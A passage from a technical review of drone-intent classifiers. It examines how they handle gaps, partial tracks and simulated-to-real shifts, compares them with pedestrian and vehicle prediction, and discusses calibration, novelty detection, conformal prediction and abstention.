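The author chose how large to make each change, so that figure does not predict accuracy at a real site. It would probably have been lower with larger changes and higher with smaller ones. None of the changes involved an operator trying to deceive the classifier. Bayizere expects real attackers to fly erratically, make false starts and imitate civilian flights, but the simulator does not reproduce these tactics.

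### Gaps in the track

Missing data can reduce accuracy even when the manoeuvres are familiar. Niu and colleagues removed increasing amounts of the data and measured the accuracy of BLAC, which fills gaps before it classifies a flight.

| Data missing | BLAC accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98.3% |
| 10% | 96.8% |
| 20% | 93.3% |
| 30% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 86.5% |
| 50% | 73.3% |
| 60% | 60.8% |
| 70% | 45.6% |

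BLAC's accuracy falls by about 12 points when 40 per cent of the data is missing, and by another 13 when 50 per cent is missing. At that point, each feature has an average of six of its 12 values left. A smooth curve through six points can still follow a steady climb, but it may miss a short dive. Even with 70 per cent missing, BLAC is more accurate than a classifier that always predicts "surveillance", the most common intent, which would be right 24 per cent of the time.

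BLAC tolerates moderate gaps well, as its designers intended. But the test flights come from the same source as the training data, so the results don't show how well BLAC would handle gaps in unfamiliar flights.

In AeroIntent, Chen and colleagues combined the two difficulties by cutting one continuous stretch out of each radar track in the unseen-program test, without retraining the networks. A drone passing behind a building would leave a similar gap, and a single long gap can hide an entire turn. When the gap covered 40 per cent of the flight, Attention-TCN-BiGRU's macro-F1 fell from 62.1 to 53.2 per cent and AeroMIR's from 69.8 to 59.5 per cent. AeroMIR still had a clean camera image during the radar gap, which a defender might not have at night or in fog.

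The adapted BLAC's score fell by only 1 percentage point, from 46.0 to 45.0 per cent. The design may handle gaps well, or the network may have been making little use of the missing part of the track. A small loss is reassuring only if the initial score was good, and the adapted BLAC had one of the lowest scores as well as the smallest loss.

The two best systems' scores fell by about 9 or 10 points when 40 per cent of the radar track was missing. In Su and Zhang's camera tests, three of the four classifiers dropped about 20 points or more on unseen programs. The comparison is rough because the inputs and measures differ, but it suggests that a complete track of an unfamiliar manoeuvre can be harder to classify than an interrupted track of a familiar one.

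### A quarter of the flight

A guard needs the label before the drone arrives, so accuracy on complete flights may overstate how useful a classifier is. Chen and colleagues repeated the unseen-program test with only the first part of each radar track. The figures below are macro-F1 scores.

| Share of radar points available | Attention-TCN-BiGRU | AeroMIR |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47.3% | 44.4% |
| 50% | 52.8% | 58.5% |
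| 75% | 57.1% | 67.0% |
| 100% | 62.1% | 69.8% |

With three quarters of the track points, AeroMIR scored within 3 points of its result on complete tracks. It lost 25 points when it had only a quarter of them, and fell behind the network that used radar alone. The best system on complete flights may therefore not be the best choice when early warning matters most.

The networks had trained only on complete flights, so short tracks were unfamiliar input. Training them on partial flights as well might have reduced this loss. The shares refer to radar points rather than time, so they don't translate directly into seconds of warning.

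*From Behavior to Natural Language* reports 73.1 per cent accuracy from one minute of flight data, not far below its overall accuracy of about 79 per cent. That is a good result for a slow reconnaissance flight, but waiting a minute may take too long against a fast attacker, because a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 1.8 kilometres in that time.

Training on partial flights can't help if the early part of the track contains no sign of intent. Bayizere writes that in the simulated attacks, those signs appear only in the last five to eight seconds of the 30-second window, when the drone settles on a steady heading and starts its final descent. Real attackers may commit to an attack earlier or later than the simulated ones, and nobody can tell which from the simulator.

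### From flight logs to real radar

All of these tests use simulated data, so they can't measure the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance when a model trained on simulated data is used on real sensor data. In a NASA study, *Aerial Object Trajectory Classification by Training on Flight Controller Data*, Holbrook, Garrett and colleagues measured a similar gap between two kinds of real data. They trained a classifier on logs that aircraft had recorded of their own flights and tested it on radar tracks. The classifier identifies the type of aircraft, not its intent.

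The work began because a drone that NASA had fitted with a small radar and a collision-avoidance system kept swerving to avoid things that were not aircraft. Classifying the radar tracks might prevent this, but the team had only about half an hour of radar data for training, compared with about 204 hours of flight logs from 422 flights.

The classifier is a support vector machine, an older method that places boundaries between classes, rather than a deep network. It sorts tracks into light aircraft, small fixed-wing drones and small multirotor drones using 13 statistics, such as the average and variance of horizontal speed. The team resampled the logs to nine measurements per second to match the radar, and left out radar cross-section because the logs don't contain it.

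The classifier was about 99 per cent accurate on the flight logs. Using the first second of each of the 59 radar tracks, it classified 47 correctly (79.7 per cent). It recognised all 21 light aircraft, 15 of 22 fixed-wing drones and 11 of 16 multirotors. With four seconds of data, it classified 48 of 54 tracks correctly (88.9 per cent).

The drop from 99 per cent probably overstates the effect of moving to radar. The 99 per cent was measured on the classifier's own training samples, and accuracy is usually lower on new samples, even from the same source. An earlier NASA classifier trained on radar tracks scored 84.4 per cent on the first second of track, only about 5 points more than the one trained on logs. The earlier task differed somewhat, because it included a class for objects that are not aircraft and had no multirotors. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the remaining error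 comes from having only one second of track. Holbrook and colleagues also point out that the logs contain none of the radar's noise or signal loss.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to train on one source of tracks and classify tracks from another. But the test tracks come from three aircraft on three days, and aircraft type is easier to classify than intent. A light aircraft usually flies faster than a small drone, so a classifier can tell them apart largely by speed. The same small drone can fly a delivery, a reconnaissance mission or an attack at similar speeds. A similar change of sensor could therefore reduce an intent classifier's accuracy considerably more than it reduced this one's.

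### Fifteen army flights

One small public test applied a network trained on simulated threats to real radar tracks. *Aerial Threat Detection around Critical Infrastructures* (Cosuti, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Padova, used recorded flights of a DJI Inspire 2, a commercial drone. Members of the Dutch Army flew the drone around a truck that stood in for a guarded building and recorded its tracks with a military ground radar. Ten of the flights imitated attacks, which in the thesis means spying on the site, and five were harmless.

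Cosuti trained an LSTM to predict a drone's position three time steps ahead, using about 400 simulated spying flights that were straight, circular, spiral or a mixture. The network should predict flights like these fairly well and other flights badly, so the system calls a flight an attack if the average prediction error is below a threshold, and harmless if it is above.

The classifier labeled all 15 flights correctly. For the eight attacks with individual results, it needed five to 23 time steps, averaging about ten. The steps in the real data were one to five seconds apart, so a typical alarm came after about ten to 50 seconds.

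This is evidence that patterns from a simulator can carry over to radar tracks, but with only 15 flights, luck could have played a large part. A system that raised a false alarm on 45 per cent of harmless flights would still get five out of five harmless flights right about one time in 20. Cosuti also set the threshold by hand, and a threshold that suits one drone, one radar and one site may not suit others.

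The attack flights were also easy to tell apart from the harmless ones. In the examples the thesis describes in detail, the attack flight circles the truck, while the harmless one follows a nearly straight line. The test included nothing like a harmless drone circling a nearby building to inspect its roof, which would be much harder to classify.

### What field trials have covered

No field test of intent recognition from 2025 or 2026 is public. The published trials cover the earlier steps of detection, tracking and identification (DTI). *An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions* (2024) describes a way to compare commercial counter-drone systems, which its developers tried out in two operational trials. Linehan's *Rapidly Developed Counter-Drone Prototype Succeeds at NATO's Bold Machina* (2025) reports that a team led by officers studying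 at the US Naval Postgraduate School tested a new drone-detection system at sea in September 2025, during a NATO exercise in the Netherlands.

Research on drone intent still relies on simulation. Wang and colleagues report more than 96 per cent accuracy for their substation system on simulated flights, and Yun and colleagues also tested their method with numerical simulations. Armed forces and manufacturers may have run unpublished field tests, but outsiders can't use those results to judge a classifier.

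Bayizere planned to work with Rwanda's civil aviation authority to collect at least 500 labelled real flights per intent class by the end of 2026, but the revised preprint lists this work as not yet started. It also calls for recordings of birds, ordinary aircraft, wind and radio interference, because a test with only drones can't show how often a system raises an alarm when no drone is there.

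## Do intent predictors for pedestrians and road vehicles fail in the same way?

Networks that predict what pedestrians and drivers will do next fail in largely the same way as those for aircraft and drones. They also lose accuracy, often a lot of it, on recordings from another city or another team. Road researchers can measure this on real behaviour because several teams have published large recordings of ordinary traffic. Anyone can train a network on one team's data and test it on another's, which nobody can yet do with hostile drones. But the road results are only a limited guide to aircraft, because road users soon show what they were going to do and seldom try to hide it.

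### Will this person cross?

A crossing predictor takes about half a second of video from a moving car and estimates whether a pedestrian will start to cross one to two seconds later. The two most popular datasets are JAAD, which has 346 short clips from North America and Europe in varied weather, and PIE, which has six hours of driving in Toronto in clear weather.

Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, trained eleven networks on one dataset and tested them on the other. They kept the task, inputs and video length the same and left out the car's speed, which JAAD doesn't give in numbers.

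Whichever of the two datasets a network was trained on, it did considerably worse on the other. Some networks did worse than random guesses based only on how common crossing is. The specialised crossing predictors outperformed general-purpose video networks on familiar data, but the two types did about equally well on unfamiliar data.

The share of people who cross also differs between the datasets. It is 28 per cent in PIE, 19 per cent in the full JAAD set, and 62 per cent in a smaller JAAD set that concentrates on people trying to cross. Gesnouin and colleagues gave the rarer class more weight in training to compensate, but some of the drop in performance may still come from this difference.

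They also measured how closely the networks' confidence matched their accuracy, using the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between the two. If a network is 90 per cent confident in each of 100 answers and gets 80 right, the gap for that group is 10 points. Of six versions of one video network, the best calibrated on familiar data had an average error of 4.2 points. It used temperature scaling, which adjusts all the probabilities by a single factor chosen on held-back examples. In a second test, meant to imitate unfamiliar conditions, its error roughly doubled to 8.5 points, and only one version did worse. Another version's error fell from 7.0 to 4.2 points, the lowest in that test.

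Good calibration on familiar data therefore poorly predicted calibration in the second test. However, that test averaged the outputs of three networks, one of which had been trained on the dataset used in the test, so the result mixes the effect of unfamiliar data with the effect of averaging.

### Newer crossing predictors

Scores on familiar data have kept rising since 2022. Landry and Akhloufi (2026), in *TrajFusionNet+*, report an F1 score for crossing of 0.87 on PIE, level with the best earlier result. They also trained a single network on both datasets and tested it on each, reasoning that carmakers don't usually retrain a model for every place it will be used. This network could not use the car's speed as an input, so they also removed speed from the networks trained on one dataset. This separates the effect of losing speed from the effect of training on both datasets.

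| Training data | Car's speed included | F1 on PIE | F1 on JAAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset only | yes | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| The test dataset only | no | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Both datasets | no | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Losing the speed input accounts for 6 of the 10 points lost on PIE, but only 2 of the 8 lost on JAAD. The remaining loss is odd, because a network that had learned general signs of crossing should have improved with the extra examples, or at least not got worse. An older network's performance fell much further. After training on both datasets, it labelled practically every pedestrian in JAAD as crossing, and its accuracy there was 20 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the version trained on JAAD alone. Because both datasets were used in training, these figures don't directly measure performance on an unseen dataset.

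For *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD*, Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025) recorded dense South Asian traffic, much of it without signals or crosswalks. They measured AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen crossing pedestrian a higher score than a non-crossing one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The strongest of eight predictors scored 0.71 on IDD-PeD, compared with 0.79 on the JAAD dataset and 0.86 on PIE. IDD-PeD has its own training portion, so the lower score probably reflects traffic that is harder to predict rather than a failure to transfer. The same predictor scored 0.74 by day and 0.65 at night, and another fell from 0.65 to 0.51.

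Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025) report in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* that vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of images and text before being applied to a specific task, generalise better than conventional vision networks. But in *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026), which used virtual-reality scenes, off-the-shelf vision-language models performed worse than a network built for the task. The best of them overtook it, by 9 per cent in accuracy, only after further training on crossing examples.

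### Where will this car go?

Vehicle researchers usually predict a path rather than a label, so their task is closer to estimating a drone's destination than its purpose. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) converted three large datasets to a common format: nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and the robotaxi company Waymo's dataset. The three networks it tested receive two seconds of a car's motion and propose six paths for the next six seconds. The error is the distance in metres between the car's true end point and the nearest of the six proposed, plus a penalty of up to 1 if the network gave that path a low probability. The figures below are for MTR, the largest of the three networks.

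| Training data | Training paths | Error on nuScenes | Error on Argoverse 2 | Error on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Among the networks trained on a single dataset, the one with the lowest error on each test dataset was the one trained on it, but the increase in error from training on a different dataset varied widely. Training on Waymo instead of nuScenes raised the error on nuScenes by only 8 per cent, whereas training on nuScenes instead of Waymo made the error on Waymo about three and a half times as large.

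Some of these losses could come from differences in sensors and labelling. To reduce those differences, Feng and colleagues repeated the test between cities within one dataset, using 10,000 examples per city and a smaller network, AutoBot. When trained in Pittsburgh, AutoBot had an error of 2.4 in Pittsburgh, 2.7 in Boston and 3.5 in Singapore. When trained in Singapore, where people drive on the left, it had an error of 4.9 in Pittsburgh. A change of city can evidently be enough to cause a large loss, even when the same project collected all the data.

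### Did more data close the gap?

Training on more data narrowed the gap but did not close it, most clearly for AutoBot. When Feng and colleagues trained it on the full 1.8 million Waymo paths instead of 30,000, its error fell from 4.42 to 3.73 on nuScenes and from 4.04 to 3.23 on Argoverse 2. Networks trained on each dataset's own full training set still had lower errors, 3.36 on nuScenes and 2.51 on Argoverse 2.

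Variety in the training data helped independently of its size. When every training set had 30,000 paths, models trained on Waymo's data still transferred best, with an error of 4.04 on Argoverse 2, against 4.48 for models trained on nuScenes. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the mix of driving, since Waymo's data contain about twice as many turns as either of the other datasets.

The pooled training set in the bottom row of the table includes training data from all three test datasets, so the results show only that a network can do well in several places it has trained on. That is useful to a carmaker who can record in every city where its cars will drive, but much less useful to a defender expecting an unfamiliar attack.

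In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) found that most networks transferred worse after training on Waymo's data than after training on Argoverse 2, even though Waymo's had more than twice as many examples. They had expected the opposite, and the result seems at first to contradict the benefit of a larger training set. The table gives the average distance, in metres, between the first-choice path of one of their networks and the true path.

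| Training data | Error on Argoverse 2 | Error on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Waymo | 1.46 | 0.82 |

Yao and colleagues compare each trained network's error on its own dataset with its error on the other. Error did not rise when the network trained on Argoverse 2 was tested on Waymo's data, but it rose by 78 per cent when the one trained on Waymo was tested on Argoverse 2. However, Argoverse 2 was the harder test in their set-up. Comparing the two networks on the same test data removes that difference and reverses the result. Training on the other dataset instead of the test site's own raised error by 39 per cent on Waymo's data and only 26 per cent on Argoverse 2. For this network design, then, Waymo, the larger dataset, transferred somewhat better. A drone classifier could likewise keep its score at a new site merely because the flights there are easier, and finding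 out how much worse it does than it could would require comparing it with a classifier trained on that site's flights.

Work in 2026 has not removed the problem. In *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the mechanics of steering into a network and tested it against eight others on unseen datasets. It had the lowest errors, but none of its six predicted paths ended within two metres of the car's true position in 40 per cent of cases on nuScenes and 32 per cent on another dataset.

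Researchers have become better at predicting where the losses will be large. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) tested one type of network on all 552 ordered pairs of 24 road and pedestrian datasets. They also trained a separate network to summarise each dataset as a cloud of points, and calculated how well one cloud covers another. Poor coverage went with large errors (the rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Differences in average speed alone gave 0.62, so part of the result is that fast traffic is hard to predict from slow traffic. The coverage measure is more practical than a theoretical bound that permits any error rate, but it only ranks datasets and doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy. It also needs recordings from the new setting, which a defender can make of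 a site's everyday traffic but not of future attacks.

### What carries over to aircraft

The most transferable lesson is that a difference of two or three points on a developer's own test set is little help to a buyer choosing between networks. On roads, as in AeroIntent, a lead on familiar data often shrank or vanished on unfamiliar data. The road results also support putting variety ahead of quantity when collecting flights. Another thousand runs of the same attack program would add little if real attackers fly differently.

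The size of these losses doesn't carry over to intent classifiers for aircraft and drones. Trajectory errors are measured in metres, which have no equivalent in a list of intents. Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross is simpler than naming a drone's purpose, because the two classes, crossing and not crossing, cover every case. A drone classifier has to deal with balloons, police flights and jobs that aren't on its list.

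Road researchers can also retrain a predictor on labelled data from a new setting, which air defenders mostly can't do. In *STEP* (2025), networks trained on Argoverse 2 did badly on a dataset of roundabouts, but further training on a small part of that dataset brought them about level with a network trained on it from scratch. Such data are easy to label, because a few more seconds of recording show where each car went. Air defenders may never find out why an unknown drone passed a base and left, and if they shoot it down, they can't observe what it would have done next.

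Even in road datasets, the intent label records what the pedestrian did rather than what they wanted. Bokkasam and colleagues contrast two pedestrians who both seem about to cross. In Toronto the car gives way and the person crosses, while in the South Asian recording the car drives on and the person stays put. The two may have wanted the same thing, but the datasets label them differently because the drivers behaved differently. Tests on road data are therefore better evidence about systems that predict whether a drone will approach a building than about systems said to infer its purpose.

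Deception is the other large difference. Pedestrians hesitate, stop and turn back, sometimes after they have started to cross, but rarely to deceive anyone. Road predictors lost accuracy with almost nobody trying to cause errors, whereas a hostile pilot can look for the flights that a classifier gets wrong. Aircraft classifiers could still lose less accuracy than road predictors, because a pedestrian can stop within a step and the predictor has half a second of video, while a delivery or survey flight may give a radar several minutes of data.

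## Can a classifier tell that a flight lies outside its training data?

An intent classifier would be much safer to use if it could recognise unfamiliar flights and decline to label them. Existing methods can often do this when a flight looks very different from the training data, but nobody has shown that they can when an ordinary drone flies with a new purpose, because published work on intent recognition has barely tested this. Chen and colleagues write that AeroMIR's scores rank the intents and do not measure risk, and their benchmark does not test novelty detection or abstention.

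### Confidence and accuracy

The simplest warning sign is low confidence, meaning a low probability for the chosen intent. This works only if confidence matches accuracy, a property called *calibration*. When a well-calibrated classifier states 95 per cent confidence, it is right about 95 per cent of the time. If only 70 of 100 such predictions are right, an operator who relied on the stated confidence would expect five errors and get 30.

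The *expected calibration error* (ECE), which Gesnouin and colleagues used for crossing predictors, averages such gaps over groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σₛ (nₛ / N) × |accₛ − confₛ|

Here nₛ is the number of predictions in group s, N is the total number of predictions, accₛ is the share of the group that is right, and confₛ is the group's average confidence. Suppose the classifier also makes 300 predictions at 60 per cent confidence and gets 57 per cent of them right. The ECE is then 0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 3, or 8.5 points. This is much smaller than the 25-point gap among the most confident predictions, which a guard is most likely to act on.

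A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful either. On a test with five equally common intents, a classifier that gave each intent a probability of 20 per cent for every flight would have an ECE of zero but couldn't distinguish between them.

The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by a constant, T, before the softmax. In the earlier seven-class example, T = 2 would lower the probability of attack from 53.6 to 35.6 per cent. Attack would still be the most probable intent, so the label would not change. But two flights with the same scores get the same correction, even if one is routine and the other is unlike anything in the training data.

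### Calibration on unfamiliar data

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of estimating confidence on images, text and online advertising data. Calibration got worse with every method as the data moved further from the training data. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images, but its error rose considerably on heavily distorted ones. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, performed best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. With most methods, networks trained on handwritten digits still gave very confident answers when tested on a completely different set of images.

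*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent image-network designs were underconfident on familiar images. On unfamiliar images, their confidence rose relative to their accuracy, which partly cancelled the underconfidence and often reduced the expected calibration error (ECE). Older designs were overconfident on familiar images and much more so on unfamiliar ones.

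Calibrating the newer networks on familiar images could therefore worsen their calibration on distorted ones. Temperature scaling raised the ECE of one of them by 1.8 and 3.4 points at the two most severe levels of distortion. Published intent classifiers are mostly small networks trained from scratch on a few thousand samples, so they may have more in common with the older designs.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested 420 networks on realistic changes such as new medical scanners and new locations. Networks that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles improved calibration in both cases. For single networks, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images, helped most. This often made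 calibration worse on familiar data, and it didn't help ensembles. A team working on flights could try the same with tracks of birds or cars, but results from images may not carry over.

### Rebuilding the track

A *novelty detector* checks whether the input resembles the training data, regardless of the classifier's confidence. The Cranfield hybrid network, which Fraser and colleagues trained on real drone flights converted to simulated radar tracks, has a novelty detector as its second output. The detector uses an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reproduce its own input.

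The system first cuts a track into windows and standardises the features. An encoder turns each window into an internal summary, which the classifier uses to choose one of the four intents. A decoder, in this case an LSTM, tries to rebuild the original window from the summary. During training, the network adjusts its weights to reduce both the classification loss and the reconstruction error, which for one window is

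E = (1/MT) Σⱼ Σₜ (xⱼₜ − x̂ⱼₜ)²

Here xⱼₜ is the value of feature j at time t, x̂ⱼₜ is the rebuilt value, M is the number of features and T is the number of time steps. Because the network has practised only on familiar flights, it should rebuild those well and others badly. The system marks a track as anomalous if its error exceeds

ε = μ + 3σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors on the training data. Fraser and colleagues expect about 99.9 per cent of the training data to fall below this threshold. That is right if the errors follow a bell curve, but squared errors often include a few very large values. For an arbitrary distribution, mathematics guarantees only that no more than 10 per cent lie above the threshold.

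| Window | Training error | Validation error | Test error | Error on "anomalous" flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 0.18 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 4,748,758 |
| 16 seconds | 0.19 | 1.43 | 0.48 | 2,368,608 |
| 32 seconds | 0.20 | 1.79 | 0.51 | 1,068,318 |
| 64 seconds | 0.23 | 1.52 | 0.37 | 556,331 |
| Average | 0.20 | 1.44 | 0.45 | 2,185,504 |

The errors on the anomalous flights are so large that almost any threshold would catch those flights. But even the validation flights, which belong to the four familiar classes, have an average error about seven times the training error. If σ were 0.2, the threshold would be 0.8, well below the validation average, and the detector might flag many ordinary flights. Fraser and colleagues do not report the threshold, the share of anomalous flights it caught, or the share of familiar flights it wrongly flagged.

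With an error of 2.2 million, these flights also seem to have been very easy to recognise as different. Standardised features normally have a standard deviation of about 1 in the training data, so a mean squared error of 2.2 million corresponds to a typical error of nearly 1,500 standard deviations. If positions in the training data had a standard deviation of 100 metres, that would be about 150 kilometres. Fraser and colleagues say only that the flights had different patterns, but a difference this large probably comes from something basic, such as the scale of the distances or the units. A simple range check would probably have caught these flights too.

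The result is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would respond to a police drone following a car or a delivery drone slowing down beside a fence. Both drones would fly at ordinary speeds and distances, and the reconstruction error might be 0.5 or 2 rather than two million.

Some unfamiliar flights may be easier for an autoencoder to rebuild than familiar ones. *Cognitive Fusion of ZC Sequences and Time-Frequency Images for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which an autoencoder rebuilt the smooth parts of images more easily than the fine detail. If tracks behave similarly, an autoencoder could rebuild the track of a drone flying straight at a building with less error than that of a routine mapping flight with many turns.

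### Recognising an unknown class

*Open-set recognition* combines the two tasks, so the system has to label members of the known classes correctly and reject everything else as unknown. Researchers test it by leaving some classes out of training. They often report the AUROC, another name for the AUC used for crossing predictors. Here the AUROC is the probability that an unknown object gets a higher novelty score than a known one, so guessing still gives 0.5.

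The closest aerial evidence comes from camera-based object detection. In *Model-Agnostic Open-Set Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection for Reliable UAV Perception*, Loukovitis, Arsenos and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on aeroplanes and helicopters and used drones as the unknown class. The detector represents each object as a list of numbers, and they fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to these lists for each known class. The system accepts an object as known only if its softmax confidence is high and it clearly fits one distribution better than the other.

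This method reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the benchmark, compared with 0.94 for the best score based on softmax alone. On images from real flights, after retraining on artificially degraded images, the combined method reached 0.87 and the softmax score 0.80. Combining the two checks evidently helped, and it helped more on real flights.

These figures depend on first discarding detections with very low confidence. Without that step, one method reached 0.85 and the others stayed below 0.76. The second check shares a weakness with softmax. It compares the clouds only with each other, so an object far from both can still pass if it is much closer to one.

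A drone looks different from an aeroplane, but a flight with an unknown intent may look no different from one with a known intent. Even unknown types of drone can be hard to detect by radar. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, simulated the radar echoes of spinning rotors. Their network recognised known types with 91 per cent accuracy, but its AUROC for detecting two unknown types was only 0.56. When a racing drone was the only unknown type, the AUROC was 0.25, so the racing drone usually scored as more familiar than the known types did.

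The same network was very good at separating the two unknown types from each other, which would be useful once somebody had established that they were unknown. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes a system that groups rejected radio signals and learns each group as a new type of drone. This would be harder for intents, because we can't tell what operators wanted just from grouping similar unexplained flights.

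### A list of intents with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* replaces a classifier's single label with a set of labels. Under certain conditions, the set contains the correct label with a probability chosen in advance, such as 90 per cent. The method works with any trained classifier but needs a separate group of labelled flights, the calibration set.

For each calibration flight, a simple version computes a score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gave the correct intent, so a higher score means a worse prediction. With n calibration flights and an allowed error rate α, the threshold τ is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ when scores are sorted from lowest to highest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 flights and α = 0.1, τ is the 90th lowest score. The set for a new flight includes every intent that would score τ or lower if it were the correct one.

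If τ is 0.70, the set includes every intent with a probability of at least 30 per cent. In the earlier example, attack had 53.6 per cent and feint 32.5 per cent, so the operator would see "attack or feint". This is more informative than "attack" alone because it shows that feint also met the threshold.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration flights and the new flight are equally likely to have occurred in any order. The new flight's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 90 per cent probability that it falls in the first 90 and does not exceed τ. This argument doesn't require the classifier to be accurate or well calibrated, though a poor classifier produces larger sets.

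The argument fails under distribution shift because scores on unfamiliar flights tend to be higher, so more than 10 per cent of those scores exceed τ. It can also fail if the calibration set is sampled carelessly. For example, if the set consists of thousands of overlapping windows from ten flights, a window from an eleventh flight is not exchangeable with them. If the flight's true intent isn't on the list of intents, no prediction set can contain it.

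Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, measured how much less reliable conformal prediction becomes when its calibration data come from a simulator. Their network estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a picture, and the conformal method gives a set of possible answers. They calibrated the method on computer-generated images, aiming for the set to contain the true answer 90 per cent of the time, and tested it on photographs of a model spacecraft.

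| Photographs | Calibration images | True answer in set | Set empty | Set not empty but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse light | Computer-generated | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Diffuse light | Restyled to look real | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Direct light | Computer-generated | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Direct light | Restyled to look real | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

A user who gets an empty set can at least tell that something is wrong. The answers in the last column are more dangerous because they look normal. When the target was 70 per cent instead of 90, the sets produced with computer-generated calibration data contained the true answer for only 10.4 per cent of the photographs in diffuse light and 1.5 per cent in direct light.

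Chenni and colleagues fixed most of this by using another network to make the calibration images look like the photographs. This required real photographs but no labels for them. It also made the answers much less precise. In two examples, the regions around points on the spacecraft became roughly eight to ten times as wide. Restyling an image leaves the spacecraft's position unchanged, so the label stays correct. Engineers could similarly add realistic radar noise to simulated flights, but this would not add manoeuvres that a real attacker might fly and the simulator never produced.

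An overall figure can also hide poor results on unfamiliar flights. Suppose that 90 per cent of flights are familiar and their prediction sets contain the true intent 94 per cent of the time, but the sets for the other flights contain it only 54 per cent of the time. The average is still 90 per cent. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports this pattern in a test where a tenth of the images were altered. The standard method met its 90 per cent target overall but fell short on the images that the classifier handled least reliably.

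Detecting a shift in the data doesn't show whether conformal prediction's coverage guarantee still holds. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. With a 90 per cent target, the prediction sets contained the right answer between 12 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Standard shift detectors raised an alarm on all eight tasks, and the strength of their signals was almost unrelated to how much coverage was lost. Lee used decision trees rather than neural networks, but a detector that can't distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones would also be of little use at an airfield.

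### Declining to answer

In *selective prediction*, the system labels a flight only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains and leaves the decision to a person. The share of flights it labels is its *coverage*. (In conformal prediction, coverage means the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer.) A higher threshold usually reduces both errors and coverage, as in these invented figures for 1,000 flights.

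| Confidence required | Flights labelled | Wrong labels | Error among labelled flights | Flights left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 0 |
| 60% | 800 | 96 | 12% | 200 |
| 90% | 500 | 20 | 4% | 500 |

The best threshold depends on how many flights staff can examine and how much harm a wrong label does. A threshold chosen on familiar data may also fail on new data. The 100 predictions at 95 per cent confidence, of which 70 were right, would all pass the strictest threshold in the table, but their error rate would be 30 per cent instead of 4. Ovadia and colleagues mixed familiar and unfamiliar texts in a similar test of a small LSTM and found that ensembles gave the best trade-off between accuracy and confidence.

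A classifier's average error can fall because it has stopped labelling one intent. A classifier that abstained on nearly every probe would make few mistakes about probes but would rarely recognise them. A useful test would therefore report the abstention rate for each intent as well as the error rate.

Abstaining also uses up warning time, and somebody still has to decide before the drone arrives.

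A confidence threshold and a novelty detector catch different problems. A well-flown feint resembles the attacks in the training data, so a novelty detector is unlikely to flag it, but a good classifier would split its probability between attack and feint, and the threshold could then catch it. If a classifier gives 99 per cent confidence to one intent for a flight unlike those in its training data, only the novelty detector could reject the label. A system would need both, though neither would detect a smuggler's drone that flies exactly like a delivery drone.

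### Unfamiliar does not mean hostile

Fraser and colleagues describe a high reconstruction error as a possible sign of a malicious drone. Their four training classes are all ordinary jobs, so an attack might well look unusual, but so might a rescue flight, a new survey pattern or a drone with a failing motor. Cosuti's system, tested on the Dutch Army flights, uses a similar measurement in the opposite way. Its network was trained on simulated spying flights, so it classifies a flight with a high prediction error as harmless. In both systems, the error measures only how much a flight differs from the training flights, so what a high error suggests depends on which flights the designers chose for training.

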